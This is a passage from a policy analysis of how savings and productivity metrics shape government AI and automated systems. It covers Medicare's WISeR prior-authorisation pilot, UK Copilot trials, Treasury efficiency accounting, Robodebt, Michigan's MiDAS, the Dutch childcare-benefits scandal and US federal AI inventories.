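| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; had dealt with most of the causes |
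| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Technical problems after a late start; on schedule from 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters; "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

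*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained from CMS. According to the records, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

Those numbers are hard to interpret. A refusal rate above 50% would be alarming if most of the requests were sound, but reasonable if most were for useless treatments. The 20,000 refusals may also include many that doctors later got reversed by sending in a missing document. A proper comparison would need each company's requests, first refusals and final refusals, broken down by treatment.

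The most detailed evidence about patients comes from Washington, where Virtix does the reviews. In April, the state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The sample is small and hospitals have an interest in the outcome, but exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain a delay that long. In Ohio, doctors responding to Innovaccer's feedback survey described patients crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients elsewhere called the trial "horrendous". These accounts make harm very plausible, but nobody has yet measured how many patients lost treatment they needed.

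Some of the delays began outside the companies. Every request needs a tracking number from the regional contractor, whose systems can take 24 to 36 hours to create one. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice*, a set of answers to doctors' questions, attributes delays at one location to staff who kept submitting requests under the wrong type of billing number.

### Congress and the pilot

On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded on procedural grounds that CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it, because the notice that launched it counts as a rule. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance and changed nobody's rights, since the coverage criteria stayed the same.

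GAO disagreed, partly because of the payment formula. The regional contractors still issue the formal denials, but they must follow the companies' decisions, so in effect the power to decide has moved to firms that earn money by reducing spending. GAO thought this could affect which claims succeed but noted that the actual effect was still unclear, so its decision isn't a finding that the companies have refused too much.

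The decision opened a faster route to repeal, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains. Democrats tried it in July, but the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up their resolution. The pilot has opponents in both parties, though. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred the use of federal money to run WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare.

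That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that left the pilot running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. The pilot was still operating in early December, and its opponents had another chance to stop it in the next spending bill.

### The payment formula or the rushed launch?

Critics blame the fee for WISeR's problems, while the companies blame the hurried start. Some of the failures earned the companies nothing under the fee formula, which helps to separate the two explanations.

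A company gets no fee for a request it hasn't decided, so the launch explains Genzeon's backlog, Innovaccer's missing portal and the request that waited 83 days much better than the fee does. The same is true of Innovaccer's plan to approve everything, which would have given up every possible fee, although the company may not yet have been able to refuse requests properly.

It is less clear whether the fee caused the blank refusal letters. They look like a software fault, but a doctor who doesn't know why the company refused a request will find the refusal harder to correct, and the company earns money if the refusal stands. The fee therefore gives the company less reason to fix the fault quickly.

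Many refusals could have come from either cause. Doctors new to the process would have left out documents, and reviewers new to Medicare's rules would have misread some of them. According to a Senate Finance Committee background note (2026) written in support of repeal, companies often meet the three-day limit by refusing at first, which forces the doctor to resubmit. An initial refusal would protect the company's timeliness score and keep its chance of a fee. But an overworked reviewer paid a fixed fee would also be tempted to refuse an incomplete file on the third day, so the time limit might produce these refusals even if companies received no share of the savings.

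The formula is the same for all six companies, so it also can't explain differences between them. If Virtix refuses far more than the others for the same treatments and similar patients, the cause is more likely to be its software, staff or reading of the rules. The formula might still explain why all six refused more than the regional contractors would have.

Several kinds of data would help to tell the causes apart:

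- **Refusals over time.** Problems caused by the launch should fade as the companies and doctors gain experience, while the effect of the fee should last. Analysts would have to follow the same doctors throughout, because exemptions distort the overall rate. Suppose half of 1,000 requests come from doctors with a 95% approval rate and half from doctors with a 60% rate. The companies refuse 22.5% of requests at first, and 40% once the first group becomes exempt, even though no decision has changed.
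- **Independent reviews of both refusals and approvals.** Clinicians with no stake in the result could re-examine a random sample without knowing the company's decision. Confusion should lead to mistakes in both directions. If the fee is to blame, wrongful refusals should greatly outnumber wrongful approvals, especially for expensive treatments.
- **What changed before a reversal.** If doctors win on resubmission by adding a missing document, the first refusal may have been fair. If they win with the same file, it probably wasn't.

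CMS should already have much of the data on timing and resubmissions, since it requires the companies to report both. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

CMS also chose the six states so that it could compare them with others under the same regional contractors. That comparison should show how the pilot as a whole affects spending and health, but it can't isolate the effect of paying companies a share of savings, because the test states also got advance approval, new technology and new reviewers. In the cleanest test, CMS would pay some companies a fixed amount per review and keep everything else the same. CMS has said it may add companies and regions in future years, so it could run this test in some of the new regions. It would be worth doing before the list of treatments grows, since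 a June 2025 planning document raised the possibility of including cancer treatment and air ambulances, for which a wrongful refusal or a few weeks' delay could do far more damage.

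## How does the metric shape evaluation?

Medicare's payment formula will get a fair test only if officials commission one. Governments tend to commission studies of whatever they have promised to improve, and the promise for AI in British offices has mostly been to save time. In 2024 the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs technology projects across departments, gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant. GDS defined the tool's value as efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction, so it didn't measure whether the public got a better service.

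### Four trials of the same assistant

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes how 12 organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot in the last three months of 2024. The assistant drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches a user's files from inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Near the end of the experiment, GDS asked staff how much time the tool saved them each day. They picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year over 225 working days of seven and a half hours.

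Capping the top answer at 60 minutes was cautious, but in other ways the survey probably overstated the average time saved. Staff couldn't report that the tool had slowed them down. Only 7,115 of the 20,000 replied, and they were keener than the rest. Just 2% of them hadn't used Copilot, while about a fifth of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't reply saved nothing, the average falls to about 9 minutes.

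One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), ran a more detailed study of its own 1,000 licences. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), 300 people kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts counted the time as lost if the person didn't use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot. Suppose an official saves 15 minutes on one draft, then spends 25 minutes on another and throws it away. DBT's method would record a net loss of 10 minutes, but a survey with no answer below zero couldn't record a loss.

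DBT found small time savings on most kinds of task, the largest on written work, but scheduling and making images took longer. It found no evidence that the savings had made anyone more productive. Analysts also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and someone who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, quality and accuracy varied a lot from task to task. By the earlier rule of thumb for trials, a comparison this small can reliably detect only a very large difference, around 1.7 standard deviations.

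The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used a much bigger comparison group. It gave Copilot to 3,549 head-office staff from October 2024 to March 2025, then surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusting the results for differences such as grade, job and keenness on AI. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. They also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. But licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated, and DWP took no measurements before the trial began.

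DWP's 19 minutes is also hard to compare with GDS's 26. The savings on two of the eight tasks, searching for information and writing emails, were 26 and 25 minutes, so the 19 is probably an average per task, not a daily total. Some of the "non-users" may also have been using other AI. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those sometimes used tools their department hadn't given them. If DWP's staff were similar, comparing Copilot users with "non-users" shows what a Copilot licence adds to other AI use, which is less than the full effect of AI.

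The Australian Government's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* also relies mainly on what users said about their own work. The trial covered about 7,600 staff and took place in the first half of 2024.

| Trial | Staff with Copilot | Comparison group | How evaluators measured time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS | 20,000 (7,115 replied) | None | Users' estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
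| DBT | 1,000 (300 diaries) | Five people in observed tasks, six in interviews | Users' estimates, plus 11 observed sessions | Small savings on most tasks; no evidence of higher productivity |
| DWP | 3,549 (1,716 replied) | 2,535 non-users from a random sample, but licences not allocated at random | Staff's own reports | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Australia | About 7,600 | None | Users' estimates | 69% of those surveyed said they worked faster |

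Copilot very probably saves some time on writing and summarising, and most people who have it want to keep it. How much time it saves is much less certain. DBT's licence holders used Copilot an average of 1.14 times per working day, so if they were typical, each use would have to save about 23 minutes to reach GDS's figure. That is believable for a summary of a long meeting but not for an email.

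### When saved minutes don't become output

DBT also interviewed six people in similar jobs who didn't have Copilot. They had noticed no improvement in the productivity of colleagues who did. This could still be consistent with the time savings that many of those colleagues reported.

Suppose an official writes a briefing in 40 minutes instead of 60. If the minister reads briefings only on Thursdays, the decision comes no sooner, and output rises only if the official spends the 20 minutes saved on other work that counts as output. DWP's users said they moved their time to work like project delivery, strategic planning and supporting senior leaders. That may well be worth more than routine work, but it is much harder to count. Easier drafting can also give other people more to read, and a survey of the writers won't measure that.

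Managers often decide how to use the time AI saves. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) describes research with social workers who used AI to transcribe their meetings. They hoped to spend less time on paperwork and more with the people they support, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. If the tool saved a social worker with 20 families three hours a week, each family could get nine more minutes a week, or the manager could assign the worker two more families. Only the second plan would raise cases per worker, by 10%. Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, warns that heavier caseloads could drive people out of the profession and eventually lower productivity.

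As with computers, larger gains may depend on reorganising the work. Hill compares AI with electric motors, which American factories could buy in the 1880s but got little from until the 1920s. At first, factory owners used a motor to turn the same central drive shaft that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came when they put a motor in each machine and rearranged the factory floor. A three-month trial that adds Copilot to existing jobs comes closer to measuring the small early gains than the larger ones that came with reorganisation.

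Some offices can turn saved time into output without much reorganising. The economist Diane Coyle mentions a council that says AI cut administrative time in adult social care by 44%, which let it start reducing a backlog. People were already waiting, so the freed hours had an obvious use, and the council could check the result by counting how many people were still waiting.

### From 26 minutes to £45 billion

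On 2 June 2025, the day GDS published its findings, a minister told Parliament in a written statement, *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the experiment had used "a robust methodology". GDS had been more careful, warning that the savings were self-reported and that readers should consider them alongside other research on how such figures translate into real impact.

The warning was not widely repeated. *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) reported the 26-minute saving alongside the government's aim of saving £45 billion a year across the public sector. *Microsoft AI saves UK civil servants two weeks of work per year*, a trade-magazine article by Chambers, described the trial as "paving the way" for that sum.

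The £45 billion estimate can't have come from the trial, because the government was already using it in January 2025, months before GDS published the results. A saving of 26 minutes a day would also fall far short of that figure. At £30 an hour, it is worth about £2,900 a year per person, or roughly £1.5 billion for half a million civil servants. If all six million or so public employees saved as much, including nurses, soldiers and teaching assistants, the total would still be under £18 billion. Reaching £45 billion through saved time alone would require each of them to save about 67 minutes a day, more than the highest value GDS allowed in its own calculation.

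The £45 billion includes cash and productivity benefits from AI and other digital technology, so it doesn't depend on Copilot. But someone who reads the two figures in one article could easily take the first as evidence for the second.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing on such claims, also called *Measuring up*, by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies. They reviewed existing studies of AI and productivity in the British public sector and took no new measurements. Parker summarises the results as mixed, with some gains, some losses and a wide range of estimates, and calls the evidence on large-scale use thin.

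The briefing finds that most studies measure only time or money saved. Few examine whether services got better or fairer, or whether staff were better off. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that many estimates leave out the lifetime cost of the technology and what else the money could have bought. AI companies often help to design the research, and Parker says they are too often "mark(et)ing their own homework". Workers and the public rarely have a role in the design.

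Deshmukh and Davies also criticise surveys that ask people to estimate their own time savings without letting them report that a task took longer. The GDS survey fits that description. Other researchers split jobs into tasks and ask a language model which ones AI could do. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* reports the institute's objection that the models end up judging their own abilities. Markson adds that the civil service now has tools that automate productivity estimates, so a flaw in one method could spread to many departments' plans.

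The effects these studies leave out could be good as well as bad. Both GDS and DBT heard that Copilot particularly helped staff with disabilities, and one DBT user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". The statistical evidence is weaker. DBT ran 14 tests for differences by health condition or disability, and only one was significant at the 5% level, on whether neurodiverse staff were more likely to recommend Copilot. One such result in 14 could easily be chance. DBT's finding also concerns fairness between civil servants. None of the three British trials measured whether some members of the public got a worse service than others, and DWP's could have shown little about claimants because it excluded frontline Jobcentre staff.

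The institute wants researchers to publish ranges instead of single figures, check self-reports against observed work, and track error rates, user satisfaction and equal access from the start. The government doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the briefing, but it is setting up an AI Economics Institute and testing new research methods, both of which Parker welcomes.

### Britain's 2% target

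A department also has to show the finance ministry that it is meeting its savings target, whatever an evaluation finds. In the Autumn Budget of 2024, the government set a 2% target for efficiency, savings and productivity in 2025–26. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), published in October, reports that departments found £16 billion, or 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets excluding overseas aid, with £9.2 billion from efficiencies and £7.2 billion from savings.

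In the Treasury's departmental plans, an efficiency must not reduce output. Savings are other cuts in planned spending, for example because of lower demand, a change of policy or a cancelled project. A department that cancels a planned AI system can therefore count the money as a saving straight away, while one that builds the system must subtract the building cost from any efficiency it claims.

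All 17 departments in the results exceeded 2%, but only eight would have done so on efficiencies alone. The housing and local government ministry had the highest figure, 15.7%, made up of £588 million in savings and £7 million in efficiencies. Health accounts for 63% of the national total.

Departments measure efficiencies against what they would otherwise have expected to spend. If an office spent £100 million last year, expected to need £110 million this year for the same work and managed with £106 million, it reports a £4 million efficiency although its spending rose. This is a sensible way to allow for rising costs, but a department can report a larger efficiency by forecasting higher spending. The departments supply the figures, and the National Audit Office hasn't audited them.

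The Financial Reporting Advisory Board's *Efficiency reporting* (2025) restates the principle that an efficiency should not harm outputs or outcomes, but this can be hard to verify. DWP, for instance, reported £24 million in efficiencies from improving its online services so that fewer people phoned. Some of that saving may have come from people who gave up and went without help, rather than from people who found what they needed online, and the published results include nothing to distinguish the two.

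### What the accounts leave out

HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* sets the rules and describes itself as "primarily a financial tool". It covers gains that officials can express in money. HM Treasury's companion guide, *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) Summary, key definitions and criteria guide*, distinguishes efficiencies that release cash from those that have a monetary value but don't release cash. The UK government's earlier technical note, *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025), explains that cash-releasing savings reduce a department's budget, while some improvements, such as higher quality, don't.

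The minutes that AI saves mostly don't release cash. About 17 people must each save 26 minutes a day to free one full-time post, and their work has to be similar enough for the others to absorb it. That might be possible in a large processing centre but is much less likely in a policy team of six. A clearer letter to a claimant releases no cash unless it prevents a phone call. The framework's example of an efficiency is a call centre that handles 5,000 queries a day with half the staff because it has automated the logging and sorting of calls. A finance director who is short of the target has a good reason to expand a tool like that before one that gives social workers more time with families.

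AI's share of the £9.2 billion is unknown. The Treasury sorts efficiencies into six categories, and AI could contribute to most of them.

| Category | Efficiencies, £ million | How AI might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and service redesign | 2,590 | Redesigned digital processes, earlier detection of problems |
| Other (about 80% from NHS England) | 2,398 | Unknown |
| Workforce and organisation | 1,934 | Fewer staff, or more work from each |
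| Markets and competition | 1,364 | Better contract management |
| Estates and condition | 539 | Probably very little |
| Technology and digital transformation | 366 | Automation |

The technology category is the smallest, at £366 million, or 4% of the total. AI could account for less than that, because the category also includes money saved by switching off old systems, or for more if it helped to cut staff elsewhere. The Treasury gives four worked examples, including one about LED light bulbs, and none of them mentions AI.

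Early allocations from a £3.25 billion fund to make government leaner included AI projects, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury seeks technical efficiencies of 'at least 1% a year' from departments*. If nobody records what those projects saved, the next round of funding will have to rely on forecasts again. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* calls for as much detail as the previous government published. Harvey-Rich's IFS article *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions* warns ministers against seeking more efficiencies before departments have delivered the ones already planned.

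### What other governments measure

Britain measures the effects of government AI more than most countries do. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 36 member countries, not including Germany or the United States, about 2023 and 2024. All but one used AI somewhere in government, but only 10 reported any study of its financial or other effects, even a forecast. Only six had looked at how government AI affects society.

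Yet 18 of the 36 countries said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings. At least eight of them must therefore have relied on evidence from elsewhere, such as other governments or suppliers. The OECD questions whether expectations and pressure are driving adoption more than proven value. Some countries will have more evidence of their own by now. Britain and Australia, for example, published most of their Copilot results near the end of the survey period or after it.

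Only eight countries had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI. One of them, Estonia, requires every public service provider to offer a feedback form for its online services. Complaints are a biased sample, because people who have given up seldom complain, but they are cheap to collect and can reveal mistakes that no internal measure would. For example, the hypothetical benefits office that refused 800 eligible people a month would have received complaints from some of them.

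In the OECD's examples, success mostly means speed or volume. A South Korean tool cut the time needed to prepare tender documents by 70%, and an Icelandic chatbot handles 90% of the messages that citizens send to the government's central portal. The Icelandic figure doesn't show how many people got the right answer, which an office could estimate by having staff check a few hundred conversations.

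### The case for counting minutes

Simple measures are quick, and a rough figure may be more useful than a careful one if it arrives before the decision. GDS published its results five months after its trial ended. DWP's more careful study took ten months, and by then the department had long since given all its staff a free version of Copilot, which the study didn't cover. DBT also tested its own AI tool, Redbox, until March 2025. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), which evaluated the tool, came out 18 months later, two months after the government had replaced the department with a new one.

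Asking everyone the same question also makes it easy to compare groups and spot where a tool isn't working. GDS found that the professions least satisfied with Copilot also saved the least time, and that policy teams had trouble with conflicting sources. Its usage data, which cost almost nothing to collect, showed that at most 23% of licence holders used Copilot in Excel in any month, compared with 71% in Teams.

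A rough figure is often good enough. If a licence costs £300 a year and an hour of staff time is worth £30, Copilot pays for itself by saving ten hours a year, or less than three minutes a day. Even the pessimistic estimate of 9 minutes a day is three times that. This conclusion depends on staff using the saved time well, which a survey about minutes can't measure.

Departments could test the effect of AI licences without giving up much speed. When more people want a licence than can have one, managers can draw lots, then compare winners and losers on something the office already records, such as cases closed, days taken to reply or decisions overturned on appeal. The Department for Business and Trade came close to doing this when it gave about 300 of its licences to randomly chosen staff. But only 54 of the 300 diaries in its evaluation came from that group, and it didn't compare them with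 people who had missed out in the draw. A lottery also prevents volunteers' tendency to be keener on AI from skewing the comparison. The Department for Work and Pensions tried to correct for this afterwards with statistics, but couldn't be sure it had succeeded.

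## What happened when systems were aimed at savings and fraud?

A savings target for office software mostly affects the staff who use it, but one for welfare payments takes money from claimants, so it matters a great deal how officials decide who owes money. Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands got this badly wrong in the 2010s. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning. Australia used a fixed rule, and Michigan appears to have done so too.

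### Robodebt

In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government adopted a package of welfare checks that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). Most of the savings were to come from the scheme now known as Robodebt, which looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the rule worked. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 and assigned the result to each fortnight. If that amount was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for evidence to explain the difference. It demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't supply that evidence.

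Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The annual total is A$26,000, so the rule assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight and counts that amount as undeclared earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The checks went back to 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips that were years old.

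The law didn't allow officials to calculate benefits this way, and lawyers in the welfare policy department had warned of this in 2014. The March 2015 submission to Cabinet ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that submission, and that another had misled the ombudsman, who cleared the scheme in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

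The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or almost A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). Some of them went without food, and some died by suicide. After the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that the averaging broke the law, the government cancelled the debts and promised refunds. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. According to OPAX's entry for the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), Parliament passed a law in September to stop the compensation from counting as income, which might have reduced some victims' benefits.

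Averaging would have produced false debts whatever the government's aim, but an office trying to pay people correctly would have had little reason to use it. The lawful method was to find out what each person had earned in each fortnight, which takes staff time and would have found less money to recover. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, says officials went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The savings target was therefore a main cause of the harm, though an honest submission to Cabinet might have stopped the scheme before it began.

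### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state auditor also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years. The state wanted its new computer system, MiDAS, to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

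From October 2013, MiDAS decided fraud cases automatically and imposed large penalties. It also searched up to six years of old claims. Carr describes a system that contractors programmed to check eligibility and intercept suspected fraud, which sounds more like fixed rules than a trained model, though press reports have called it AI.

The system made about 50,000 fraud findings in under two years, and Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explains that the often-quoted error rate of 93% applies only to findings that no human reviewed. A separate state audit found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so that figure alone may not show how often the system was wrong.

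One cause was missing data. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a fault in importing files, so the system often accused people without the information it needed. The agency also failed to notify many people properly, so they could not appeal in time. It took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

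The state reimbursed many people for lost benefits, and in January 2024 a judge approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 of them, or around $6,700 each before legal fees. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state has acknowledged it didn't have anyone check the computer's conclusions.

Incomplete files would have caused mistakes under any metric. An agency that judged itself by correct payments could still have wrongly delayed benefits, but it would have had no reason to fine people because its own data was incomplete. The evidence against the metric is weaker here than in Australia, because no document shows officials choosing a faulty method to reach a savings figure. A human check and proper notice would probably have prevented most of the harm even if the agency had kept its revenue goal.

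### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs. Between 2004 and 2019 it stopped the payments of tens of thousands of parents and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

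Most of the wrongly accused parents were migrants or the children of migrants. For some of this period, the tax office used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, but the model only helped to choose whom to examine. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes testimony that "they were not automated decisions" and that someone had made each one on purpose.

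*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), a 2024 inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces part of the problem to budget cuts. The government told agencies to save money without deciding where. The agencies responded with "business cases", which used the money they expected to recover to help pay for more enforcement. The inquiry found that this gave them a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

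The law made that incentive much stronger. Suppose a parent receives €10,000 and can't document €200 of it, and an investigation costs €500. The office loses €300 by investigating if it can recover only the €200, but gains €9,500 if it can demand all €10,000. The same savings metric would have led to far fewer investigations under a law that limited repayment to the amount in doubt.

The inquiry also blames ministers, Parliament and the courts, which knew how devastating the policy was and failed to protect people. The full-repayment rule would have ruined families under any metric, so the law looks like the main cause, with the business cases adding more victims. The government resigned in 2021. Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple still trying to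 get their children back from foster care.

In all three cases, a wrong demand counted as money recovered until someone overturned it. Old payslips were hard to find in Australia, Michigan's notices were inadequate, and Dutch judges sided with the tax office. These obstacles made errors harder to overturn, which hurt the people accused and kept the recovery figures high. Before collecting any money, an agency can have experienced staff re-examine a few hundred randomly chosen cases so that it doesn't depend on appeals to find errors.

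### What is American government AI for?

Federal agencies in the United States listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, from early plans to retired systems. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) uses a higher total for 2024 and gets 69%. Some of the growth comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it started to report research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

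In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, an essay for Georgetown University's Beeck Center, Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) argue that a significant share of government AI looks for fraud, rule-breaking and risk, while too little helps people get what they are entitled to. According to an estimate that GAO attributes to the White House budget office, eligible Americans go without more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year. This is partly because claiming them is so much work. Sidhu and Merluzzi would judge government AI by faster approvals, fewer wrongful denials and shorter waits.

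AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which counts the uses under each of its main topics, supports only part of this argument.

| Topic | Uses | Share of all 3,611 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 758 | 21% |
| Administration and IT | 818 | 23% |
| Law enforcement | 285 | 8% |
| Health and medical | 272 | 8% |
| Service delivery and benefits processing | 206 | 6% |
| Other listed topics | 526 | 15% |
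| None of the listed topics | 746 | 21% |

Few uses are labelled as helping to deliver services or benefits, as Sidhu and Merluzzi suggest. But fraud isn't one of the listed topics, so the labels don't show how much of the work looks for it. A fraud model could be listed under law enforcement, finance or even benefits processing. Sidhu and Merluzzi note that about half of recent uses are "mission-enabling", a category that covered finance, personnel, IT and similar work in the 2024 inventory. It made up 46% of uses that year, compared with 9% for services and benefits, according to *AI in Action*, a federal summary. Much of the government's AI therefore seems to be for running offices rather than catching people or directly helping them.

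Most agencies don't pay benefits, so a low overall share is also unsurprising. The Social Security Administration does pay them, and 17 of its 33 AI uses support services or benefits. A count of uses also gives a small pilot the same weight as a system that affects millions of people. Medicare's fraud unit uses about 250 models to help review four to five million claims a day, according to Sidhu and Merluzzi. Testing the essay's argument properly would require reading the descriptions of individual uses and finding out how much each costs and how many people it affects.

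The inventory gives better reason to worry about appeals. Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning the AI is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects. They reported an established appeal process for 16 of these and one in progress for 78, and gave no answer for another 317. A missing answer doesn't prove that people can't appeal, but given what happened in Michigan, it would be sensible to check before launching another system.

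### The case for looking for fraud

Money lost to fraud can't pay for anyone's benefits. GAO's *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2025) estimates that the federal government loses $233 billion to $521 billion a year to fraud, based on data from 2018 to 2022. Even the low end is more than the $140 billion in unclaimed benefits. Government Executive's *Agencies doled out $186B in improper payments last year, GAO says* (2026) reports that agencies made at least $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025, up $24 billion from the year before. The fraud and improper payment figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, and improper payments include honest mistakes as well as fraud.

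Michigan also shows what can happen when controls are too weak. Bridge Michigan reports that, according to a state audit, the agency that had wrongly accused thousands of people paid an estimated $10.2 billion during the pandemic to claimants who were ineligible or might have been. An agency that measured only how quickly it approved claims would have counted those payments as successes.

Software can find some kinds of fraud without guessing at anyone's circumstances. Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026) describes a ring of 100 applicants who filed 450 applications in 24 states and got $2.6 million in pandemic loans. A program that compared the applications with one another could have flagged the ring before the government paid out any money. Robodebt instead used a yearly total to infer what individuals had earned, years after the government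 had paid them.

Timing also affects how much damage a mistake does. A wrong flag before payment delays someone's money, which can be serious for a family with no savings, but staff can correct it within days. A wrong flag years later creates a debt, sometimes with a fine. An agency could reasonably credit a fraud team for money it stops before payment, provided the agency also counts the eligible people whose payments are delayed and how long they wait.

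### Counting approvals instead

Sidhu and Merluzzi cite Wisconsin as an example of AI used for a better goal. The state department that licenses nurses, contractors and cosmetologists used AI to shorten the wait for a licence. In 2023 and 2024 it issued 35% more licences than in any earlier two-year period, and new licence holders earned an estimated $54 million in extra wages by starting work sooner. If a typical worker earned $1,500 a week and started three weeks earlier, the extra wages would have gone to about 12,000 people.

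It is unclear how much of this came from AI, because Sidhu and Merluzzi don't separate its effect from that of extra staff, better online forms or a rise in applications, any of which could also increase the number of licences. The 35% figure also measures output and doesn't show how long anyone waited. The department could better estimate the tool's effect by comparing waiting times over the same months for professions that got it early and those that got it late. It would also need to check whether the licences it issued faster went to qualified people.

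There is even less evidence on AI that helps people claim benefits. The Public Benefit Innovation Fund has given $8.5 million to eight projects, including some on unemployment insurance and access to benefits, but no measurements of their effect on take-up appear to have been published. A government that already holds income records could run a fair test at little cost. It could randomly select half of the people who seem to be missing out on a benefit, use the tool to help them first, and compare how many in each half received money six months later.

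A finance ministry that counts only savings would have little reason to run that test, because every successful claim adds to spending. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam's government on its AI, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The city had chosen to look for faulty applications instead.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

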